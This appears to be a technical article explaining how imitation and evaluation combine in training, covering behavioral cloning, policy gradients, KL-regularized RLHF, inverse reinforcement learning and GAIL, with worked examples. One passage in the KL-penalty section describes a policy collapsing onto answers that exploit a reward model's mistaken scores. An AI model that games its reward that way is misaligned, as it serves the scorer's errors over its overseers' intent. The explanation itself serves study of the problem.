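# How learning algorithms mix imitation and evaluation

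## Demonstrations and evaluations as training signals

Imitation and evaluation provide two kinds of training signal in machine learning. In imitation, the learner starts from recordings of someone else doing a task, and training adjusts it until its behavior resembles the recordings. In evaluation, the learner acts first. A person, another model or a fixed check then scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Speech transcription systems, for example, learn mostly by imitating transcripts that people typed, while a program that gets better at a game by winning and losing learns from evaluation.

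Imitation is widespread in machine learning. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that object recognition systems copy human labelers and translation systems copy human translators, although few researchers think of this work as imitation. The clearest exception he saw was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns from rewards.

Large language models now learn from both signals, usually one after the other. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained. The model first learned to imitate roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. People then compared answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a second model learned from these comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts and was trained to increase the scores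 that the second model gave its answers.

### Terms, and an example with three answers

A policy is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each situation, or state, s. In current systems the rule is usually a neural network. One run through a task is a trajectory, and the number of steps in it is the horizon, H. A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) writes these as x and y. The whole response normally counts as one action with one reward, though each token (a word or piece of a word) can also count as a separate step.

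The demonstrator is the person or model whose recorded behavior the learner copies. The rater is the person or model that scores or compares someone else's behavior, normally the learner's. Each score or comparison is an evaluation, and it counts as approval when the rater is the overseer whom the system serves. Reward is the number that an RL algorithm is designed to maximize on average. It can come directly from a rater, from a reward model (a network that predicts raters' judgments), or from a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

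Lambert introduces reward with a thermostat that earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. A log of someone switching the heater on and off would be a demonstration of the same task. The log would include the exact times to switch, which the reward lacks, but would contain the target temperature only indirectly.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The demonstrator gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a rater scores them 1, 2 and 0. A policy that copies the demonstrator perfectly matches those probabilities and scores 1.2 on average, while one that maximizes the score always answers B and gets 2. We can't tell from these numbers why the demonstrator usually answers A when the rater prefers B. B may be harder to come up with than to recognize, or the rater may be wrong about it.

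### The loss, the reward and their gradients

The simplest way to imitate is behavioral cloning: supervised learning that raises the probability of the demonstrator's actions. People who train language models call it supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats SFT explicitly as a case of cloning. Training minimizes the negative log-likelihood

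L(π) = −E[ log π(y | x) ], with x and y drawn from the demonstrations.

E stands for the average. In the example, the perfect copy has a loss of 0.90, the lowest possible. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time has a loss of 1.10. A policy that always answers B has an infinite loss, because the demonstrator sometimes says A and this policy gives A probability zero.

The RL objective is the expected reward

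J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ], with y drawn from the policy π itself.

Here the average is over the learner's own answers, so changing the policy also changes what goes into the average. The way around this is the identity ∇π = π · ∇log π, where ∇ (the gradient) is the direction in which a change of the network's parameters increases a quantity fastest. Writing J as the sum of π(y | x) · r(x, y) over all answers and applying the identity to each term gives the policy gradient. It belongs beside the gradient for cloning, and *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets out the two in matching notation:

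Cloning: −∇L = E[ ∇log π(y | x) ], with y from the demonstrator.

Reward: ∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) ], with y from the learner.

Behavioral cloning and the policy gradient both raise the log-probability of answers. Cloning raises it for the demonstrator's answers and weights them equally, while the policy gradient raises it for the learner's own answers in proportion to their scores. Because probabilities must sum to one, a large increase for one answer also lowers the probability of the others.

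Suppose the learner starts by giving each answer a probability of one third. Each training signal pushes on the learner's logits, the raw numbers that a network turns into probabilities. The cloning push on each logit is the demonstrator's probability minus the learner's, a formula that also appears in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026). This gives +0.27 for A, −0.03 for B and −0.23 for C. The reward push is the learner's probability times the amount by which the answer's score exceeds the learner's average score, which gives 0 for A, +0.33 for B and −0.33 for C. When the learner reaches the demonstrator's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the cloning push is zero, but the reward push is −0.12, +0.24 and −0.12, so it keeps moving the learner toward B.

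One can write the cloning gradient as an RL gradient. *GFT* (2026) does this by importance sampling, which averages over the learner's answers and reweights each to make up for how often the learner gives it. Cloning then has the form of RL with an unusual reward. In the version that *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives, the reward is 1 for an exact match with the recorded answer and 0 otherwise, divided by the learner's probability of that answer. That paper concludes that both objectives reduce to the RL objective.

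The algebra is right, but the conclusion seems to need a qualification. Averaged over the demonstrator's answers, the peculiar reward is the demonstrator's probability divided by the learner's. When the learner starts out equally likely to give each answer, the reward is 1.8 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.3 for C. As the learner's probabilities approach the demonstrator's, all three rewards approach 1, and a reward that is equal for every answer doesn't push the learner toward any of them. By contrast, a rater's score of 2 for answer B stays at 2 however often the learner gives B.

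The gradients differ in where the answers come from and how much weight each answer gets, and these can vary independently. A training procedure can weight the demonstrator's answers by a score, or it can let the learner act and use the demonstrator to judge or correct the result. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that with rewards of 0 or 1, the second gradient also becomes likelihood training. The learner fits its own successful answers, and prompts on which it succeeds more often count for more.

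### KL divergence in its two directions

Comparing a policy with a demonstrator takes a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over y of p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) ).

The KL divergence KL(p ‖ q) is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q generally changes its value. When a policy is trained toward a fixed target, the forward direction, KL(target ‖ policy), averages over the target's answers, and the reverse direction, KL(policy ‖ target), averages over the policy's answers.

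Cloning minimizes the forward KL. Song and colleagues note that the cloning loss differs from the forward KL only by a constant that the policy cannot influence, so the two have the same gradient. In the example, this constant is 0.90, which is the loss that even a perfect copy would have.

The two directions penalize different errors. If a policy drops answer C and gives A two thirds of the time and B one third, the forward KL is infinite, because the demonstrator gives C and the policy never does. The reverse KL is only 0.11. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, states formally that an omitted answer makes the forward KL infinite and contributes nothing to the reverse KL. Its further claim that a policy can therefore collapse onto a single answer "without penalty" is a little too strong, because the probability taken from the omitted answers makes the remaining ones too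 frequent. The reverse KL is 0.51 for always answering A and 1.20 for always answering B.

Researchers call the forward direction mode-covering and the reverse direction mode-seeking, where a mode is a cluster of likely answers. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* points out that this distinction matters when the policy is too simple to match the target. If the policy can represent 0.6/0.3/0.1 exactly, both directions have their minimum there.

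The labels "mode-covering" and "mode-seeking" are also an unreliable guide to large pretrained models. Lambert reports experiments by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which RL caused substantially less forgetting than SFT, although mode-covering SFT might be expected to preserve a model's older skills better than mode-seeking RL. He also describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), who found that forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the original and the trained policy, with an R² of 0.96. They then tested the effect of the data's origin separately from that of negative weights on bad answers. Training on the learner's own output (on-policy training) accounted for the whole difference in forgetting, and the negative weights had no discernible effect.

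### Why a cloned policy's errors compound

So far the task has had one step. Over a longer task, each action changes the situation in which the next one takes place, and a policy partly determines its own future inputs. The occupancy measure describes this: it is how often a policy visits each pair of situation and action. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the version for situations alone. Multiplying it by the policy's action probabilities yields

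d(s, a) = (1 − γ) · sum over t of γᵗ · P(state s at step t) · π(a | s),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. A clone learns under the demonstrator's occupancy measure and then has to act under its own.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) explains the consequence by supposing that the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε at each of H steps. It never recovers from its first mistake, because the demonstrations contain no examples of getting back on track. The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and ruins the remaining H − t + 1 steps, including step t itself. The expected loss is therefore at most about εH², and never more than H.

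With one mistake per thousand steps, the sum for a 100-step task is 4.9 ruined steps. It would be 0.1 if each mistake ruined only its own step. Because of compounding error, doubling the task's length to 200 steps nearly quadruples the damage, to 18.8 ruined steps.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in the worst case, even one that can query the demonstrator while practicing. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, however, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that the lost reward grows only in proportion to H when the demonstrator is deterministic and the learner uses the log-likelihood loss, shares one set of parameters across all steps, and can represent the demonstrator's policy. If the total reward is also limited to a fixed range, the lost reward need not grow with H at all. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer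 tasks did not make the clone worse.

The two results are compatible because the earlier bound covers learners that must learn the right action separately for each step, whereas a shared network can apply what it learned at step 3 to step 80. Foster and colleagues find that when demonstrators vary their actions at random, quadratic growth returns in the worst case unless bad actions do little harm.

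Imitation errors can grow faster in robots than in text generators. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that when actions are continuous, such as forces, the error of a smooth, deterministic clone can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in systems that damp out disturbances by themselves. With discrete actions, such as tokens, the growth is at most polynomial. On a test system designed to be hard, random control inputs eventually did better than every learned policy. Policies that commit to several actions at a time did better than plain clones, and demonstrations that are sufficiently spread out remove much of the problem.

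All of these results stem from the training data. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) observes that training on a demonstrator's trajectories guarantees a match with the demonstrator only near those trajectories. One remedy is DAgger, an algorithm that collects the demonstrator's choice of action in the situations the learner reaches.

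On-policy reward training covers those situations from the start because the policy gradient averages over the learner's own behavior. But it has a related weakness when the reward is a learned prediction. A reward model is reliable near the answers it was trained on, and a policy trained for high scores can move away from those answers, just as a clone drifts away from the demonstrator's path.

### Scores from comparisons

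The rater in the example hands out numbers. Actual raters more often see two answers and choose one, and a formula has to turn the choices into scores. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one item to another is a logistic function of the difference of their scores:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A)))).

If B scores 2, A scores 1 and C scores 0, a rater prefers B to A with probability 0.73. The rater prefers A to C with the same probability, because the difference in scores is again 1, and B to C with probability 0.88. A reward model instead starts from the rater's choices and learns scores that make them likely, by minimizing the negative logarithm of their probability.

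The formula uses only the differences between scores. Scores of 11, 12 and 10 would predict the same choices as 1, 2 and 0, so comparisons cannot establish whether an answer is good in absolute terms. The size of the differences reflects how consistently raters choose one answer over another.

### A dial between the demonstrator and the score

InstructGPT's last stage did not maximize the score alone. RL on language models usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, and the two parts together make the objective

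λ · E[ r(y) ] − KL(π ‖ ref).

The reward weight λ sets how much the score counts relative to staying close to the reference. Many papers divide the objective by λ and write E[r] − β · KL, with β = 1/λ, so a large β corresponds to a small λ.

The best policy has an exact formula. Writing out the KL term turns the objective into a single sum,

sum over y of π(y) · ( λ · r(y) − log( π(y) / ref(y) ) ).

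The term λ · r(y) is the logarithm of exp(λ · r(y)), so it can join the reference inside the logarithm. Let Z be the sum of ref(y) · exp(λ · r(y)) over all answers, and define a new policy T(y) = ref(y) · exp(λ · r(y)) / Z. The objective then equals

log Z − KL(π ‖ T).

Z does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals T. The optimal policy is therefore the reference with each probability multiplied by exp(λ · r) and the results rescaled to sum to one.

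*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) contains a widely used version of this derivation, but the result is older. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and remarks that the people who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Now let the demonstrator be the reference. The formula gives these policies for the three answers:

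| λ | A | B | C | Average score | KL from the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 1.44 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 1.54 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.001 | 1.91 | 0.83 |
| without limit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

At λ = 0 the policy copies the demonstrator, and as λ grows it approaches the policy that maximizes the score. The odds of B against A are 0.5 · exp(λ), where 0.5 is the demonstrator's odds and exp(λ) comes from B's one-point lead in score. The odds are even at λ ≈ 0.69. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ means little without knowing the scale of the scores.

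Lambert shows that maximizing this objective amounts to minimizing the reverse KL to T. Each setting of the dial therefore imitates an imaginary demonstrator who answers with probabilities T, and pure copying is the special case in which that demonstrator is real. One can therefore argue that imitation and evaluation lie on a single continuum.

Setting λ = 0 copies the demonstrator only because the formula uses the demonstrator as its reference. If the reference instead gives all answers equally often, λ = 0 yields random answers, and λ = 1 yields answer probabilities of 0.24/0.67/0.09. In practice the reference is usually a model after SFT, so λ = 0 returns that earlier clone, including its mistakes.

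An answer that the reference never gives keeps probability zero at every λ, whatever its score. Neural networks rarely assign exactly zero, however, so a mistaken high score can make a very rare answer common. If the demonstrator gives a fourth answer, D, once in a billion times and the rater mistakenly scores it 10, the policy gives D about six times in a million at λ = 1 and 99% of the time at λ = 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy close to the reward model's training data, and warns that without it the policy can collapse onto answers that exploit the reward model's errors. The D example suggests that a penalty that is too weak can allow the same collapse, and that it can happen abruptly as λ rises.

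Whether the dial shows one continuum or mixes two different targets in adjustable proportions depends largely on whether its two ends contain the same information. Neither the demonstrator's answer frequencies (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) nor the rater's scores (1, 2 and 0) determine the other. Inferring the scores from the frequencies requires an assumption about how demonstrators choose. The obvious assumption, that they give better answers more often, ranks A and B in the wrong order here. If frequency grows exponentially with quality, A should score 0.69 points above B, but the rater scores B one point above A.

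## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations. Ng and Russell (2000) were among the first to give algorithms for it, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they intended IRL for modeling how people and animals learn and for supplying a reward to train an artificial agent.

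Cloning uses the demonstrations directly, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) first infers a reward from them and then trains an agent on it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use highway driving to argue for the extra step. Competent drivers cannot write down how much a safe following distance should count against speed, and retracing a demonstrator's path doesn't work because the traffic is different each time. A reward still applies in situations that no demonstration covers, so the learner can practice in them. A clone with compounding errors lacks that practice. However, IRL usually needs a simulator or a model of the environment to practice in.

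### Why the all-zero reward explains everything

If the demonstrator behaves optimally, a reward explains the demonstrations when no other policy would earn more of it. But a reward of zero everywhere explains any behavior, because all policies earn zero and are therefore optimal. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal.

They chose, from this set, a reward that separates the observed policy from other policies as widely as possible. One version adds up, over all states, the gap in value between the demonstrated action and the best alternative. It also penalizes large rewards and caps each one, because multiplying every reward by ten would otherwise widen the gap tenfold. The result is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

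The remedy requires a demonstrator who is clearly better than the alternatives. The demonstrator from the earlier example, who gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, does not meet this requirement. Mixing three answers is exactly optimal only if all three earn the same reward, and such a reward gives no information about which answer is better.

### Matching feature averages

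Abbeel and Ng found a way to learn from demonstrations without settling which reward is the true one. They describe each state s by a list of k features φ(s), numbers between 0 and 1 such as "in the right lane" or "has just hit another car". They then assume that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of the features, w · φ(s). A policy's expected total reward is therefore w · μ(π), where

μ(π) = E[ sum over t of γᵗ · φ(state at step t) ]

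is the list of the policy's feature averages (strictly, discounted totals). Two policies with the same feature averages earn the same reward whatever the weights are. If the averages are within a distance ε of each other and the weights have length at most 1, the rewards differ by at most ε. The learner can thus match the demonstrator's reward without knowing it.

The algorithm gets there in a loop:

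1. Start with any policy and compute its feature averages.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, on which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If the margin is below ε, stop.
4. Otherwise use RL to train a policy that maximizes w · φ, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The all-zero reward gives a margin of zero, so step 2 never selects it while a better choice exists. For the three answers, let each answer have one feature, which is 1 when the policy gives that answer. The demonstrator's averages are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Starting from a policy that always answers A, the loop runs as follows:

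| Round | Policies so far | Weights for A, B, C | Margin | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always A | −0.78, 0.59, 0.20 | 0.51 | always B |
| 2 | always A, always B | −0.41, −0.41, 0.82 | 0.12 | always C |
| 3 | all three | none separates them | 0 | stop |

A final step finds the mixture of these policies closest to the demonstrator, which here is 60% always A, 30% always B and 10% always C. The learner draws one of them at the start of each run and follows it to the end. The mixture reproduces the demonstrator exactly, but neither set of weights plausibly describes what the demonstrator wants, because the round 1 weights make A the worst answer and the round 2 weights make C the best. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their guarantee depends on matching the averages, not on recovering the reward.

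Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five styles for two minutes each. The "nice" style avoided collisions, and the "nasty" one hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies resembled all five styles. In the nasty style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the demonstrator and 0.133 for the learner; in the nice style, it averaged zero and 0.0001. Most of the learned weights also made intuitive sense. Collisions had a weight of −0.077 in the nice style and +0.234 in the nasty one. But in another style, where the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, collisions got a slightly positive weight (+0.009), although the driver was supposed to be indifferent to them.

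Each driving style in the simulator had one demonstration, much less data than the worst-case theory requires. With the simulator's 15 features, the bound is about 19,000 demonstrations for an error of a tenth of the largest possible total reward at 95% confidence.

In a second test, on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the algorithm came close to the demonstrator's performance with far fewer demonstrations than three simple copying methods needed. The comparison somewhat favors IRL, because the true reward was a weighted sum of the same features that the algorithm received, and because the algorithm could compute optimal policies from a known model of the grid, which the copying methods did not use.

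### The reward as a classifier

Abbeel and Ng note that step 2 of the loop is the same calculation as training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible margin. Here, one group contains the demonstrator's feature averages and the other contains those of the learner's policies. Christiano builds on this in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. He reads the "reward" as a classifier that recognizes the human, and RL as training the learner to pass as human. He accepts either name, since the classifier should converge toward a reward for successful, human-like performance, but he prefers "classifier" because it is less loaded.

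If this is right, the scheme is imitation that uses RL methods. Christiano concludes that it can never outperform the expert and that it copies every linearly measurable quirk, meaning any habit that shows up in a feature average. The three-answer loop supports his conclusion, since the final mixture gives answer C a tenth of the time even though the rater scores it 0.

His first conclusion holds for the final mixture but not for every policy on the list. "Always B" appears in round 1, and the rater gives it 2 points, compared with 1.2 for the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng allow the designer to skip the mixing and pick a policy from the list by inspection, as they did in the driving experiments. A designer who shares the rater's taste could pick "always B" and beat the demonstrator, but the improvement would come from the designer's evaluation rather than from the demonstrations.

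Christiano worries most about a learner that cannot do everything the human does. He imagines a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the learner can't learn how. The learner could match the human's score, which is one of the features, but the classifier may learn the rule that whoever collects a star is human. A learner trained on that rule keeps trying for stars it can't get and may end up with very few points. In the loop, the gap on the star feature never closes, so the weights concentrate on it as the other gaps shrink. Mixing in earlier policies may recover some of the points, but the margin stays above the stopping threshold. Abbeel and Ng rule this case out by assuming that the learner can optimize any weighted sum of the features as well as the human can.

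Christiano proposes fixing this by changing the demonstrations. The human inspects the classifier, sees that it relies on stars, stops collecting them, and tries to score as high as possible while still playing like the machine. The classifier then trains again on the new games. Inspecting the classifier is easy with linear weights, but he expects the general problem to be much harder because a human may be unable to follow the routes a machine takes. He suggests giving the human an assistant that carries out instructions such as "move to point X".

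Christiano also explains why the classifier has to be trained against all of the learner's past policies. If it were trained only against the latest one, the classifier and the learner could cycle indefinitely, each adapting only to the other's most recent change. GAIL, a later algorithm, uses the same setup with a neural network as the classifier. Christiano thinks the human ceiling is less fixed than it looks, because demonstrators can use AI systems themselves and so give the learner something better to copy.

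### Maximum-entropy IRL

Different policies can match the demonstrator's feature averages. If the only feature is "the answer is A" and the demonstrator answers A 60% of the time, any policy that also answers A 60% of the time matches, whether the rest of its answers are all B or all C. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolves this by choosing the matching distribution with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. In this example, that distribution is 60% A, 20% B and 20% C, with B and C equally likely because the feature doesn't distinguish between them.

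For tasks in which each action has a certain outcome, the principle leads to a formula for the probability of a whole path ζ:

P(ζ) = exp( θ · f(ζ) ) / Z(θ).

The vector f(ζ) contains the path's feature totals, θ contains the reward weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of the numerators over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Demonstrators can therefore make mistakes, as long as mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. The all-zero reward no longer fits every set of demonstrations, because it now predicts that all paths are equally likely.

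Training chooses the weights that make the demonstrations most likely. The log-likelihood of one path is θ · f(ζ) − log Z(θ). Differentiating the left-hand term gives f(ζ). Differentiating log Z(θ) gives the sum of P(ζ) · f(ζ) over all paths, which is the feature average under the current model. Averaged over the demonstrations,

∇L = demonstrator's feature averages − learner's feature averages.

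The gradient is zero when the averages match, so the method meets the same condition as Abbeel and Ng's loop but produces a single policy. Listing every path would take too long, so Ziebart and colleagues work backward from the end of the task to get the action probabilities, then forward from the start to calculate how often the learner visits each state.

Now give each of the three answers its own free score. If all scores start equal, the gradient matches the cloning pushes from the earlier example, because with one free score per answer the likelihood is the cloning likelihood. Training ends when each score equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability plus a constant: −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, or the same numbers with 5 added to each. (Inverse Q-learning extends this link between log-probabilities and rewards to longer tasks.)

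These scores contain no information that a cloned policy lacks, and maximizing them can even do harm. Because they rank A above B, the resulting policy always answers A and receives less reward from the rater than plain copying does.

IRL is more useful when a few weights must account for behavior in many situations. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to 12 weeks of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They described each route with only 22 features, such as miles of each road type and the number of hard left turns. The weights did not depend on the destination, so the model could predict trips to places absent from the training data. On 7,403 held-out trips, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The overlap was 72.4% for the fastest route, 75.3% for a maximum-margin method, and 77.3% for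 a model that assigned probabilities to separate actions instead of whole paths. Most of the gain over the fastest route therefore came from learning the drivers' preferences, and a smaller part came from the maximum-entropy formula.

The maximum-entropy model and the action-based model infer different costs from the same taxi logs because they assume different ways of choosing. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first stretch, the maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-based model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each.

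### What demonstrations leave undetermined

The free constant in the three-answer example is the simplest case of a general ambiguity. Assign an arbitrary number Φ(s), a potential, to every state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount factor. Suppose Φ is 10 for a kitchen and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. A robot then gets an extra 9 points for entering the kitchen and loses 10 for leaving one step later, which discounting reduces to 9. If it stays forever, it loses 1 point per step, and these discounted losses also add up to 9. No route through the house gains or loses anything overall, so we cannot tell from the robot's behavior whether it is rewarded for entering kitchens. Ng, Harada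 and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping never changes the optimal policy. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other change to the reward except multiplying it by a positive number can make the resulting policy worse.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study what remains ambiguous about the reward even with unlimited demonstrations, and note that comparisons between trajectories leave ambiguities too. An ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data gives the same result. For example, ambiguity due to shaping is harmless when the aim is to train an optimal policy.

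Other ambiguities can matter when the environment changes. Suppose that, because of a leak, an action leads to a dry floor or a wet floor with equal probability. A reward of 4 for dry and 0 for wet has the same average as 0 for dry and 4 for wet, so both predict the same behavior. If someone repairs the leak and the floor is always dry, the action is worth 4 under one reward and 0 under the other. Skalse and colleagues use the term S′-redistribution for a change from one such reward to the other. Because of this ambiguity, an inferred reward may not transfer to new situations, though transfer was a main reason for inferring one.

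One option is to add assumptions until only one reward remains. Economists commonly set the reward of one reference action to zero. If C's reward is set to zero, the three answers score 1.79, 1.10 and 0, but the choice of zero is a convention and doesn't show whether C is a good answer. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares criterion to choose one of the compatible rewards, which at least makes explicit what the algorithm is estimating.

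Demonstrations in varied environments reveal more about the reward. Suppose the robot reaches the kitchen by pressing a button, and an inferred reward attaches the 9 points to the press. If someone disconnects the button, this reward still gives 9 points per press, without the later loss of 10. A demonstrator who ignores the disconnected button rules this reward out. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that sufficiently different environments (meaning their transition matrices are linearly independent) guarantee that a reward transfers, even when its exact values remain unknown.

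Recent work has mostly clarified the limits on what demonstrations can reveal about a reward. For demonstrators who choose better actions exponentially more often, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behavior in one environment determines the reward only up to a potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions, except that the reward also remains undetermined wherever the demonstrator has no chance of going. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies games, where recovering the exact reward can be impossible, and aims only for a reward that preserves the players' strategic behavior. Even this can fail when the demonstrations come from a single fixed pair of policies.

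All of these results assume we know how the demonstrator turns a reward into behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behavior alone cannot separate what people value from how they fall short of it. The demonstrator who usually answers A may prefer A, or may share the rater's scores of 1, 2 and 0 but think of the answers with probabilities 0.61, 0.11 and 0.28 before favoring the better ones. Either way, the demonstrator gives the answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A demonstrator with scores of 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30 who systematically favors worse answers would also behave this way. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. Observing the demonstrator in varied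 environments would not solve it either, because someone who pursues the opposite of their values behaves the same everywhere as someone who holds the opposite values and pursues them.

One hope for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is that it can outperform the demonstrator. In *Learn policies or goals?*, Christiano describes modeling human decisions as a rational part plus noise and bias, discarding the noise and bias, and pursuing the rational part with better algorithms. He found this idea intuitively appealing but thought it remained to be seen whether it could work. T-REX takes a different approach, trying to outperform the demonstrator by learning from ranked demonstrations.

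Researchers can make progress by assuming a specific bias. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers agents whose preferences between two future rewards change as the rewards draw near. Sophisticated agents foresee the change and plan around it, while naive ones do not. In tasks of limited length, the behavior of sophisticated agents with noisy choices determines the reward up to a special form of potential shaping. So even an observer who knows the bias exactly can only narrow the reward down to a set of candidates.

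## Adversarial imitation: a discriminator as the judge

A learner that only has to copy a demonstrator doesn't need to know which of many possible rewards is the true one. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, note that researchers often evaluate IRL algorithms by how well the final policy imitates, and ask why the learner should recover a reward first. Their algorithm, GAIL, trains a discriminator, a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator's behavior from the learner's. The learner earns reward for behavior that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng's loop did something similar with a weighted sum of hand-chosen features. GAIL uses a neural network, and it takes one small RL step per round instead of solving a whole RL problem.

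### The GAIL loop

GAIL needs recorded pairs of situation and action from the demonstrator, and an environment in which the learner can practice. It gets no reward from outside and cannot ask the demonstrator for more data. The discriminator's output D(s, a) is the estimated probability that a pair came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, but most later papers use this convention.) Each round has four steps:

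1. Run the current policy and record its pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator to increase log D on the demonstrator's pairs and log(1 − D) on the learner's.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)).
4. Take one RL step toward a higher total reward, then return to step 1.

The RL step accounts for what happens after an action. An action that leads back to situations the demonstrator visited brings more reward later, so the learner, unlike a clone, can learn to recover from its mistakes. For step 4, Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an RL method that limits the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one.

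They tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations from policies that they had trained by RL. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. With a simulated humanoid, it matched the demonstrator at every amount of data they tried, while cloning never got above 60% of the demonstrator's performance. Feature matching in the style of Abbeel and Ng did worse than random actions on a four-legged robot. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on one task, Reacher. Although GAIL reduces the need for demonstrations, it needed about as much practice in the simulator as RL had needed to train the demonstrators from the true reward.

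### Why the learner minimizes a divergence

Apart from an optional bonus for varied behavior, which Ho and Ermon used on only one task, the GAIL objective is

min over π, max over D of E[ log D(s, a) ] + E[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ],

where the first average is over the demonstrator's pairs and the second over the learner's. Let ρ_E and ρ_π be the occupancy measures of the demonstrator and the learner. A single pair then contributes ρ_E · log D + ρ_π · log(1 − D). Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives ρ_E / D = ρ_π / (1 − D), so the ideal discriminator is

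D*(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / ( ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a) ).

Let m be the average of the two occupancy measures. The denominator is 2m, and with D* in place the objective becomes

KL(ρ_E ‖ m) + KL(ρ_π ‖ m) − log 4.

Half the sum of these KL divergences is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the occupancy measures are identical. Since each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, a learner that reaches zero has the same policy as the expert.

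Ho and Ermon derive this from a more general theorem. Suppose an IRL algorithm chooses a reward function, penalizing some more than others, and RL then maximizes the chosen one. This gives the same policy as directly minimizing a distance between the learner's and the demonstrator's occupancy measures, with a bonus for randomness. The penalty determines which distance is minimized. Without a penalty, the learner matches the demonstrator exactly. If the algorithm allows only rewards that are weighted sums of features, the learner matches only the demonstrator's feature averages.

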